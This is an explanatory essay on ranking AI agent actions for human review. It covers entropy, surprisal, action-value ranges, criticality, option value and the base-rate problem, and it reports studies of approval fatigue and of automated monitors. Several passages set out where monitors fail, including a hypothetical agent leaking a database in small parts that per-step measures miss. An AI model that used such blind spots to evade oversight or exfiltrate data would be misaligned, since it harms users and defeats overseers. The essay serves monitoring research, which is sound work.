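# Uncertainty and surprisal as signals for choosing which AI agent actions people should review

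## Why agent actions must be sorted before people review them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing test might open a file, change a line, run the test, read the error and try again. An *action* is anything the agent does, such as calling a tool, running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or sending a message to a colleague. An *observation* is what a tool, a user or the environment returns afterwards, and a *trajectory* is the full sequence of actions and observations in one run. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the same loop in general terms, in which the model infers a next step, invokes a tool, observes the result and bases the following step on it.

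Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent is difficult to supervise because it chooses its actions at run time, based on its goal, its memory and what it observes. The developers of an ordinary program fix its behaviour before it runs, so an inspector can examine in advance how it will respond to each situation. With an agent, reviewers have no finished plan to examine beforehand, so they have to do much of the review during the run or after it.

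Agents also produce far too much for people to read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an extreme case, but it has published figures. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agent hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People seem to supervise agents less as the work gets harder. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. One explanation Anthropic offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

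### Asking a person every time

Many developers make the agent ask permission before acting. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default paused before running a command and waited for the user to approve it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone is not strong evidence of careless review, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. Users do not approve everything, as they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but this does not measure how well they spot danger, because a rejected plan may merely be clumsy. Many users have also stopped answering the prompts at all, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

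To find out what people catch when they do answer, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

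The testers stopped the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, in which a language model judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked 6 that the check had allowed, so both caught 137 and neither caught 110. People therefore stopped about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the check. In this setting, a person clicking through prompts would have added very little protection beyond the check.

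Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They blocked about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after approving many of them. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who faced it late may have included more people who click through prompts quickly.

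The study has other limitations. The testers were not guarding their own code, and a developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the study (the share of harmless commands that people or the check would have blocked), and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. For an earlier version of the check, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the result. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

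People do much better when they expect trouble. The developer Alex Wauters built a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew it was a test. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) reports that the average player missed one threat in three across more than 40,000 runs. Players missed only 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, but they approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time. That command looks innocent but runs whatever script the project file contains, and the history on screen showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files.

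People caught two in three threats when threats were common, but one in seven when a single threat appeared unannounced. This large gap suggests that the mix of cases reviewers see affects how well they work, although a game and a paid coding study are not a controlled comparison. That is a reason to sort actions besides saving time. If most harmless actions never reach a person, the remaining actions deserve more attention, and reviewers may give them more.

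People can still judge actions poorly after they have been sorted. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, because the person must follow reasoning, tool choices and plans that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review. Attentive experts can also defer to an agent. In a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an agent that was randomly assigned to favour one of two defensible options. On the analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These decisions had no right answer, so the trial does not measure missed dangers, but it does suggest that a person asked to make a decision may not make it independently of the agent.

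### How a review pipeline works

Reviewers have little attention to give to a large number of actions, so a review pipeline starts with a *signal*, a quantity that software can easily compute for every action. The software compares each action's score with a threshold. Actions below the threshold go ahead or go into a log that may never be read, while those above it go to a slower reviewer, either a person or a stronger model with time to reason. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous actions but also sends more harmless ones to the reviewer. The signal can be wrong about individual actions as long as it ranks enough of the dangerous ones near the top.

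Real pipelines often review agent actions in several stages. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes the pipeline it runs on its internal agents in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It begins with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders. An earlier OpenAI monitor shows how much such a system can filter out. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, it covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts for staff to review, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most about one alert for every ten thousand trajectories. The monitor had also flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but this doesn't show how well it caught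 problems that employees didn't notice.

### Surprisal and entropy

Some of the cheapest signals come from the agent's own model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The *surprisal* of a token x is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

s(x) = −log₂ p(x)

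With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. *Token entropy* is the average surprisal of the next token, with each possible token weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Suppose an agent has typed `git`, a program that tracks versions of code, and its model assigns probabilities to four possible continuations: 0.5 to `status`, 0.25 to `diff`, and 0.125 each to `log` and `push`. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. If the model had given `status` a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy would have been about 0.24 bits.

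Entropy can be low when surprisal is high, because entropy measures uncertainty about the agent's choice before it is made, while surprisal measures how unlikely the actual outcome was. In the second case, the entropy is low, but if the agent writes `push`, that token has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Surprisal also applies to observations. A model can assign a probability to the text that a tool returns, so an unexpected error message has high surprisal.

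### How to tell whether a signal is good enough

Three rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The *catch rate*, which many papers call recall, is the share of dangerous actions that it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are dangerous. Reviewers see only flagged actions, so precision is the rate they experience.

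A detector can have high recall and a low false-positive rate but still have poor precision. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 dangerous actions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The reviewer then has about 109 actions to check instead of 10,000, but only 9 of them are dangerous, so precision is about 8%.

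Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument in 2000 about software that watches computer logs for break-ins. The base rate is the frequency of the thing one is looking for, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging what an alarm means. In symbols, with D for a dangerous action and F for a flag:

P(D | F) = P(D) P(F | D) / [P(D) P(F | D) + P(not D) P(F | not D)]

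When P(D) is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false-positive rate is tiny too. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produced 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each touching ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected operators to learn to ignore such a system. That judgement came from studies of power stations and factories, because nobody had yet tested this in intrusion detection.

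The same arithmetic shows which improvements are worth having for agents. Each row below assumes 10,000 actions.

| Dangerous actions | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Flags | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| 80 | 90% | 1% | 171 | 72 | 42% |

A perfect catch rate barely improves precision, while cutting false positives tenfold raises it almost sixfold. The last row uses a measured rate. In its study of customers' agents, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, or 80 in 10,000. Irreversible actions include sending an email to a customer, so most are presumably harmless, and the rate of dangerous actions could be well below the 10 in 10,000 assumed here. Precision would then be below 8%.

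The chance of at least one false flag also grows with the length of a trajectory. If the false-positive rate is 1% per action and errors are independent, a harmless run of 200 actions has about an 87% chance of being flagged at least once.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*). This number is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen dangerous action above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The curve shows the catch rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from flagging nothing to flagging everything. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) plots this curve for intrusion detectors.

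AUROC is useful for comparing signals because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but this can also make it misleading. It does not depend on the base rate, so having ten times as many harmless actions of the same kind would leave it unchanged but sharply lower precision. It also includes performance at thresholds nobody would use. A team with time to read 100 actions in 10,000 cares only about the far left of the ROC curve, where the false-positive rate is 1% or less, and two detectors with equal AUROC can differ greatly there.

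Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the possible actions, not on their effects. If the labels in the `git` example were swapped so that `push`, which sends code to a shared server, had probability 0.5 and `status`, which only displays information, had 0.125, the entropy would still be 1.75 bits. An agent that assigns equal probability to two names for a scratch file has an entropy of 1 bit. An agent that assigns 99% probability to deleting a live customer database and 1% to a single alternative has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Ranking by entropy would therefore send the choice of file name to a reviewer before the database deletion.

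Entropy could still be a useful guide despite its formula, because agents may be uncertain more often before dangerous actions than before trivial ones. Something similar could hold for rare or unexpected events. Only measurement can show whether each signal rises because an action matters or because the action is unfamiliar or hard to choose.

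## What makes a moment consequential

To test whether a signal rises when an action matters, researchers need a separate measure of how much the action matters. The *consequence* of a moment is the difference in outcome between the best and worst actions available to the agent, counting harm to other people and irreversible harm. An agent with access to a live customer database and instructions to free up disk space is at a consequential moment even if it only deletes temporary files, because it could have deleted customer data.

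Consequence differs from difficulty, which is how hard it is to tell a better action from a worse one. A programmer may struggle to choose between two designs for a function that would work equally well, while almost anyone can see that wiping the customer database is a bad idea. Consequence also differs from the probability of error, which is the chance that the agent will choose badly. Multiplying the size of a mistake by its probability gives the expected loss. A 1% chance of a $1,000 mistake and a 10% chance of a $100 mistake both have an expected loss of $10, but the $1,000 mistake is ten times as consequential.

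Rare actions aren't necessarily consequential. A command the agent has never used may only print the date in an odd format, while a routine payroll run moves a great deal of money every month. Irreversible actions can be trivial too, like sending a thank-you email. Some actions are easy to reverse but have effects that aren't. An agent that puts a wrong price on a shop's website can correct it in seconds, but by then customers may have placed hundreds of orders.

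### The range of action values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, define the importance of a state as the gap between its highest and lowest action values:

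I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The range is zero if every action leads to an equally good result, and large if one of them leads to disaster.

Torrey and Taylor needed this measure because their trained program could advise a learning program only a limited number of times. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game, while the student trained for 1,000 games. Saving advice for important states usually helped slightly more than using it all at the start. Advice helped even more when the student announced its move in advance and the teacher stepped in only if the state was important and the move was wrong, so knowing that a mistake was coming was useful in addition to knowing the range.

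The range also depends on whose values are used to compute it. Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to Clouse, who applied it to the student's own half-learned values to estimate the student's confidence. A wide range meant that the student had a clear favourite. Torrey and Taylor used the teacher's fully trained values instead, which makes the range a better guide to what is at stake.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used the same range to choose what people should watch. Its algorithm ran a Pac-Man agent through 50 games and cut five short clips around the moments with the widest ranges. In one experiment, 40 people watched clips of two agents and picked the one they would like to play on their behalf. Their odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high with these clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. A second experiment,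 with 48 people, again found an advantage over random clips. The range can therefore direct people's attention usefully, but these experiments tested how well people judged an agent's overall skill, which is a different task from catching one harmful action in time.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that the range may make little sense when an agent has many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst of them. Pac-Man has at most four moves, but an agent with a command line could wipe the disk at almost any moment, so its range would be large nearly everywhere and wouldn't help reviewers tell which moments are consequential. One remedy is to count only the actions that a mistaken or manipulated agent might plausibly take, but somebody has to judge what is plausible. Another is to score the proposed action by subtracting its value from the value of the best action. Amir and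 Amir mention this difference, called *regret*, as a possible improvement. It is zero for the best action and equals the full range for the worst.

Action values also depend on the choice of reward. Points cover everything that matters in Pac-Man, but a coding agent might be rewarded in training only for passing tests. Its action values could then be the same for a clean fix and for one that exposes customers' data. To measure consequence, the values must include the customers' losses.

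### Resampling the agent's own choice

A different measure asks how much the outcome varies with the agent's own choices. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, a method for training agents that answer questions by searching the web, define the criticality of a state as

C(s) = std of R(τ), with the action a′ drawn from π(· | s)

Here π is the agent's policy, τ is the trajectory that follows from a′, R is the final reward and std is the standard deviation. To estimate this, one returns the agent to the same point several times, samples an action each time, lets the agent finish by always choosing its most likely next token, and measures the spread of the final rewards. This measure, *policy-relative criticality*, suits training because it finds the places where the agent's own choices change the result and so give it something to learn from.

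The measure shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes deterministic, however much is at stake. Suppose the agent takes its favourite action with probability 1 − ε, each action leads to a fixed outcome, and the outcomes span a range R. The variance can be no larger than the average squared distance from the favourite's outcome. That distance is zero with probability 1 − ε and at most R otherwise, so

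C(s) ≤ R√ε

As ε approaches zero, so does entropy. A state can therefore have high criticality relative to its range only if the policy has some entropy in that state. Shen and colleagues use entropy as a low-compute proxy for criticality and report that the two rise together in their search agent, but part of that relationship follows from the definition of criticality.

### Four cases

A small example shows how the measures can differ. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with a *softmax* policy at temperature 1, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to the agent's estimate of its value. Entropy is calculated with natural logarithms and given in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An outcome of 0 is fine, and an outcome of −10 is a disaster.

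- **A. File names.** The agent chooses between two equivalent names for a scratch file. Both have a value of 0.
- **B. Understood deletion.** The agent can keep a database, with a value of 0, or delete it, with a value of −10. Its estimates are correct.
- **C. Mistaken deletion.** The true values are the same, but the agent has them the wrong way round.
- **D. Undecided deletion.** The true values are again the same, but the agent estimates that both actions are equally good.

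| Case | Chance of disaster | Entropy (nats) | True range | Policy-relative criticality | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. File names | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Understood deletion | 0.005% | 0.0005 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |
| C. Mistaken deletion | 99.995% | 0.0005 | 10 | 0.07 | 10 |
| D. Undecided deletion | 50% | 0.69 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

In the understood deletion, the probability of deleting is e⁻¹⁰ / (1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.000045. The standard deviation is 10 × √(0.000045 × 0.999955), or about 0.07. Swapping the probabilities changes neither the standard deviation nor the entropy, so the mistaken deletion has the same scores.

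Entropy is highest for the choice of file name and the undecided deletion, so it groups a trivial decision with a dangerous one. The true range separates the file names from the deletions, but it is 10 for all three deletions, so it can't show which agent is about to go wrong. Policy-relative criticality correctly ranks the undecided deletion highest. Its low score for the understood deletion does little harm, since the agent will almost certainly keep the database. Its serious failure is giving the mistaken deletion the same low score, even though disaster is almost certain.

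Estimating policy-relative criticality from samples makes this worse. One would have to resample the mistaken deletion about 22,000 times to expect the agent to keep the database even once. With ten or a hundred samples, the agent would almost certainly delete the database every time, and the estimated criticality would be exactly zero.

Policy-relative criticality can fall as the stakes rise. For a softmax agent that estimates the values of two actions correctly, it equals Δ / (2 cosh(Δ/2)), where Δ is the gap between those values. The score peaks at about 0.66 when the gap is 2.4, then falls because the agent becomes much less likely to choose the worse action. Doubling the gap from 10 to 20 cuts the score from 0.07 to less than 0.001.

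The range also has these problems if it is computed from the agent's own estimates. It would still be 10 for the understood and mistaken deletions, but 0 for the undecided one, because the agent values its options equally. Catching all three deletions requires values from a better-informed source, such as Torrey and Taylor's trained teacher.

### When low entropy marks a critical moment

Shen and colleagues expect critical moments to have high entropy, but *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) calls a state critical when the policy's entropy falls below a threshold. On an empty highway, it hardly matters whether a self-driving car speeds up slightly or drifts a little to one side. But if a car ahead brakes hard, the self-driving car must slow down at once, and a good policy puts nearly all its probability on doing so.

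This works because of how Huang and colleagues train their policies. They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy for being random as well as for doing the task. It maximises the expected sum of

γᵗ [reward + α × entropy]

over the steps t, where γ discounts later steps and α sets how much randomness is worth. The policy learns to act randomly where the choice costs little and predictably where it costs a lot. With a finite set of actions, the ideal policy under this objective is a softmax at temperature α, with future entropy counted in the action values. The file names and the understood deletion are what such a policy looks like when its estimates are correct, and between them low entropy does pick out the moment that matters.

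Huang and colleagues note that a policy trained only to maximise reward may become almost deterministic everywhere, so judging by low entropy would make every state look critical. Even with maximum-entropy training, they found it more reliable than using entropy to call a state critical when the best action value exceeds the average action value by some threshold. A policy's entropy can rise for reasons unrelated to the stakes. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands, the policy can vary its commands beyond the cap without changing where the car goes.

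The main experiment used this value-based version with 60 people and two driving policies, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Some participants saw ten critical states from each policy, while others saw a one-minute drive or randomly chosen states. Only those who saw the critical states said they would take control significantly more often from the worse policy. The experiment therefore supports using action values to choose what people see, but provides less evidence about entropy.

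Comparing the best action with the average is good at finding moments when only a few actions are safe, but it can overlook a single disastrous command among many harmless ones, which is probably the more common danger for an agent at a command line. If one of 200 possible actions has a value of −10 and the rest have 0, the best exceeds the average by only 0.05. If 199 of them have a value of −10, the difference is 9.95. The range from worst to best is 10 in both cases.

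Amir, Kamar and colleagues compared uncertainty with importance as reasons to call for help in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*. A student agent learning Pac-Man decided when to ask for a teacher's attention, and the teacher then decided whether to correct its move. When the student asked because its estimated values for the available moves differed widely, a sign that the choice was important, it learned about as well as under constant monitoring, and the teacher had to look at about 11% fewer states. When it asked because the values were close together, a sign of uncertainty, it did worse than a student that asked at random half the time. Close values often meant only that no move would do much harm.

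Asking in unfamiliar states also did worse than asking at random, because those states were often unimportant. It did relatively better when the student had first trained without power pellets (the items that let Pac-Man eat the ghosts), because states near a pellet were then both unfamiliar and important. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to be more useful where mistakes are easy to undo, such as mapping new territory, but they did not test this.

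Whether low or high entropy marks a consequential choice therefore depends on the decisions an agent usually faces. Low entropy is a good sign if the agent has accurate estimates and spreads its choices whenever several options are equally good. High entropy is a good sign if the agent is mostly confident about routine steps and uncertain mainly where the outcomes differ. A language model agent fits neither description well. It may have high entropy over the wording of a comment and low entropy over whether to start work by listing the files in a folder, though neither choice matters much.

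### Irreversible actions and the value of waiting

Irreversibility is a reason to pause because an agent that waits may learn something while it can still choose. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this argument for decisions about natural resources. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. A decision-maker can develop a piece of land now or preserve it. Development is permanent, while preserved land can still be developed later, when its benefits are known. The value of keeping that choice open is

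option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where B₀ and B₁ are the later benefits of preserving and developing, and E is the expected value. In the first term the decision-maker learns the benefits and then chooses, while in the second the choice comes first. Free information cannot make the best choice worse, so the option value is never negative.

Suppose an agent is about to delete some old backups. Deleting them has a value of 2 if nobody needs them, which is 90% likely, and −10 if somebody does. Keeping them has a value of 0. The expected value of deleting is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so an agent that must decide now should delete them. If it can ask the owner first, it will delete them only when nobody needs them, for an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The difference of 1.0 is the option value, and the agent should wait for an answer as long as the delay loses less value than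 that.

The argument requires uncertainty and an opportunity to learn as well as irreversibility, according to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis. If the owner of the backups has left and nobody else knows what is in them, waiting a day gains nothing. Waiting is also pointless if every likely answer would lead to the same choice. In the understood deletion, the agent already has enough information to conclude that it should keep the database, so asking would add nothing. A thank-you email has almost no option value because sending it hardly affects the outcome.

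The information also has to arrive whether or not the agent acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed this. The assumption often holds when an agent can ask a person, but some facts can be learned only by acting. For example, an agent may have to run a database update to find out whether it works. The agent then learns nothing by waiting, though it might learn from a trial on a copy of the database.

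*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) applies the same economics to actions on computers, such as a judge publishing a sentence or a trader placing a $500 million order with one keystroke. Li argues that systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early because they treat each decision as a one-off calculation. That criticism applies to systems that ignore what they might learn later, but not to expected-value maximisation in general. Fisher's decision-maker maximises expected benefits over both periods, with no special aversion to risk, and still waits when the option value is high enough.

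If asking first is one of the agent's possible actions, and the value of asking reflects what the agent would learn, accurate action values already include the option value. Adding a separate penalty for irreversibility would count the same loss twice. But nobody has accurate values for most of the things an agent might do, so a rule to pause before irreversible actions can still be a sensible substitute.

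### Harm with no decisive moment

Some harm builds up over many steps that each look minor. Torrey and Taylor also tested Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and no single move decides the outcome. Importance varied less from state to state than in Pac-Man, and choosing when to give advice made less difference.

Agents that use tools can do gradual damage too. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how an agent that makes an unverified assumption at its second step may base every later step on it. The paper also cites research in which individually safe tool calls caused harm when an agent chained them together, because no step checked whether the previous one had succeeded.

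Measures that change one action at a time can miss this kind of harm completely. Imagine an agent that copies a customer database to an outside server in 100 parts, any 60 of which are enough to reconstruct it. If the agent will send the rest regardless, skipping any one part doesn't change the outcome. Resampling the choice to send or skip a part would give a policy-relative criticality of zero at all 100 steps, even though the agent leaks the whole database. Someone would have to block at least 41 parts to prevent the leak.

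Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the criticality of a moment as the expected drop in reward if n random actions in a row replace the agent's own, after which the agent carries on as usual. Every action is equally likely during those n steps, so the score doesn't shrink when the agent is confident. In the shooting game Beamrider, one random action usually made little difference, but 16 in a row usually hurt the agent's performance.

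These simulations are too slow to run during play, so Grushin and colleagues predict their result from the gap between the log probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions, which is faster to compute. They use this gap to estimate a *safety margin*, the number of random actions the agent can probably take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. For one Beamrider agent, 47% of losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. An overseer could prevent one of those losses only if a good move was still available by then.

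The method is harder to apply to agents that write commands. Replacing their actions with random ones would mostly produce error messages, because a random string of text is usually not a valid command, whereas a random joystick move is a plausible mistake. The simulations also have to replay the same situation many times, which is possible in a game or an isolated copy of a system but not with live customer data. Another limitation is that the log-probability gap comes from the agent's own policy. For the softmax agent in the four cases, the gap equals the range of the agent's value estimates, so it would be 10 for the mistaken deletion but 0 for the undecided one.

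Adding up regret over a trajectory is another way to catch gradual harm. Let V(s) be the value of acting optimally from state s onward. If outcomes are predictable and there is no discounting, taking action a in state s gives an immediate reward r and leads to a state s′, so the regret is V(s) − r − V(s′). When these regrets are summed over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value at the start minus the total reward, which is how far the run fell short of the best possible one. A hundred steps with a regret of 0.1 each do as much damage as one deletion with a regret of 10. A monitor that flags only single actions with a regret above 1 would miss all hundred steps, but a running total would reach 1 after ten.

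The running total works only if the monitor records what the agent has already done. In the database example, the agent could still stop in time after sending 59 parts, so all the regret comes from sending the sixtieth. Without a record of the earlier parts, the sixtieth would look ordinary.

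## How neuroscience separates novelty, surprise and salience

*Novelty* comes from comparing an event with memory, and it is high when the observer has rarely or never met the event before. *Surprise* comes from comparing the event with an expectation. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that brain researchers often use the two words interchangeably and so overlook which mechanism they are studying. *Salience* is an event's power to draw attention, which it can have without being novel or surprising. A detector that measures only one of these properties will miss events that have only the others.

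### Surprise without novelty, and novelty without surprise

A driver who presses the unlock button and then finds the car door locked is surprised, although locked car doors are familiar. The *oddball* experiment, a standard test in brain research, also uses something familiar to cause surprise. Participants hear one tone repeatedly and occasionally a different sound, such as a cow's moo. Many papers call the brain's reaction to the moo a novelty response, but Barto and colleagues point out that the participants have all heard a cow before. The moo is surprising because the repeated tone led them to expect the same tone again.

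Novelty without surprise is harder to find. Barto and colleagues think surprise may always accompany novelty, because if people are always predicting something, anything they have never met must break the prediction. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) give a counterexample in *Novelty is not surprise*. A kitchen without its fridge is novel but not surprising to someone who already knows that the fridge has gone for repair.

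Memory also stores few details, so a new detail often doesn't contradict any prediction. Reichardt, Polner and Simor (2020), in *Novelty Manipulations, Memory Performance, and Predictive Coding*, note that a new coworker may surprise someone while a familiar colleague's new item of clothing goes unnoticed. They suggest that an event interrupts what a person is doing only if it is unexpected enough to pass a threshold, which depends partly on the person's interests.

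Engineers also blur the distinction between novelty and surprise. Software for "novelty detection" usually estimates how probable each input is and flags the improbable ones. But an event that happened once, long ago, can be very unlikely to recur and still be vividly familiar if it does. Barto and colleagues conclude that such software detects something closer to surprise.

### Three formulas

Neuroscientists often call surprisal, which is −log₂ P(D) for an observation D, *Shannon surprise*.

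Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed a different measure, which depends on how far the observation changes the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M about the world, and Bayes' theorem turns these into new probabilities P(M | D) once the data arrive. *Bayesian surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old beliefs, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

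B(D) = Σ P(M | D) log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

It is zero if the observation leaves every belief unchanged.

Count-based novelty requires only a record of what the observer has met. If there are K possible items and the observer has met item s on C(s) of t occasions, Xu and colleagues define its novelty as

N(s) = −log [(C(s) + 1) / (t + K)]

The extra 1 and K treat each item as if it had been seen once before counting began. With 11 items and natural logarithms, every item starts with a novelty of about 2.4. After 100 occasions, novelty has fallen to about 1.0 for an item that has appeared 40 times and risen to 4.7 for one that has never appeared.

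Itti and Baldi illustrate the difference between the two kinds of surprise with television static, the random dots on a screen with no signal. Each frame is extremely improbable, but after the first few, the viewer learns nothing from the next one.

Suppose a screen has 10 pixels, each black or white, so static can show 1,024 equally likely patterns. The viewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the signal has failed, and then sees a pattern that no working channel could produce. That pattern had a probability of 0.01/1,024, so its Shannon surprise is 16.6 bits. The viewer is now certain that the signal has failed, which gives a Bayesian surprise of log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The next random frame has a Shannon surprise of 10 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero.

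The two measures differ by 10 bits for both frames. This follows from an identity in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, which comes from taking logarithms in Bayes' theorem and averaging over the new beliefs:

−log₂ P(D) = B(D) − Σ P(M | D) log₂ P(D | M)

The last term, including its minus sign, is the improbability that remains after the observer has revised the explanation. For static, this is the randomness of the dots. The term can't be negative when the possible observations are discrete, so an observation that greatly changes beliefs must have been improbable. But an improbable observation may change no beliefs at all. Itti and Baldi give the example of an observation that is very unlikely under both of two rival hypotheses. An outlier detector would flag it, but they call it a false positive because it doesn't help the observer choose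 between the hypotheses.

The two measures can rank events in opposite orders. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) discusses a long run of heads, a coincidence that hints at an unfair coin. Suppose an observer thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a coin has two heads. Ten heads in a row have a Shannon surprise of 9.0 bits, slightly less than the 10.0 bits of any particular mixed sequence of ten flips. But their Bayesian surprise is 4.0 bits, because they raise the probability of a two-headed coin from 0.1% to 51%, while the mixed sequence has a Bayesian surprise of about 0.001 bits.

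Bayesian surprise also depends on which hypotheses the observer distinguishes. Zarcone and colleagues give the example of a television viewer who doesn't understand English and thinks of CNN and the BBC as channels in a foreign language, so it makes little difference which one is on. Anyone who uses the measure must therefore decide which beliefs to track.

Itti and Baldi tested whether Bayesian surprise attracts attention by recording where eight people looked while watching video clips. Of 10,192 eye movements, 72% went to places with above-average surprise, rising to 84% where all four viewers of a clip looked at the same place. Surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best of the six measures they tested. However, their program computed surprise from simple features such as colour and motion, and didn't model what the viewers knew or wanted. So the result shows that this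 kind of surprise attracts gaze, but not that people were looking at what mattered most.

Attention doesn't always rise with surprise either. Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) found in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* that monkeys attended most to moderately surprising events. Zarcone and colleagues describe similar results in human infants.

### How novelty and surprise affect behaviour

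Xu and colleagues designed a task to separate the effects of novelty and surprise. Twelve participants saw an image above four grey discs, clicked a disc to see the next image, and continued until they found a goal image. Of the ten other images, seven formed a path to the goal and three were traps. At each image on the path, one disc led forward, two led to a trap and one left the image unchanged. From a trap, only one disc led back to the start of the path. After participants had found the goal five times, the experimenters swapped two images on the path without telling them.

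Random clicking would have taken about 10,000 clicks to find the goal. Participants took 118 on average in their first search, even though they had no sign that they were getting closer. They took fewer than 20 in later searches, and an average of 68 right after the swap.

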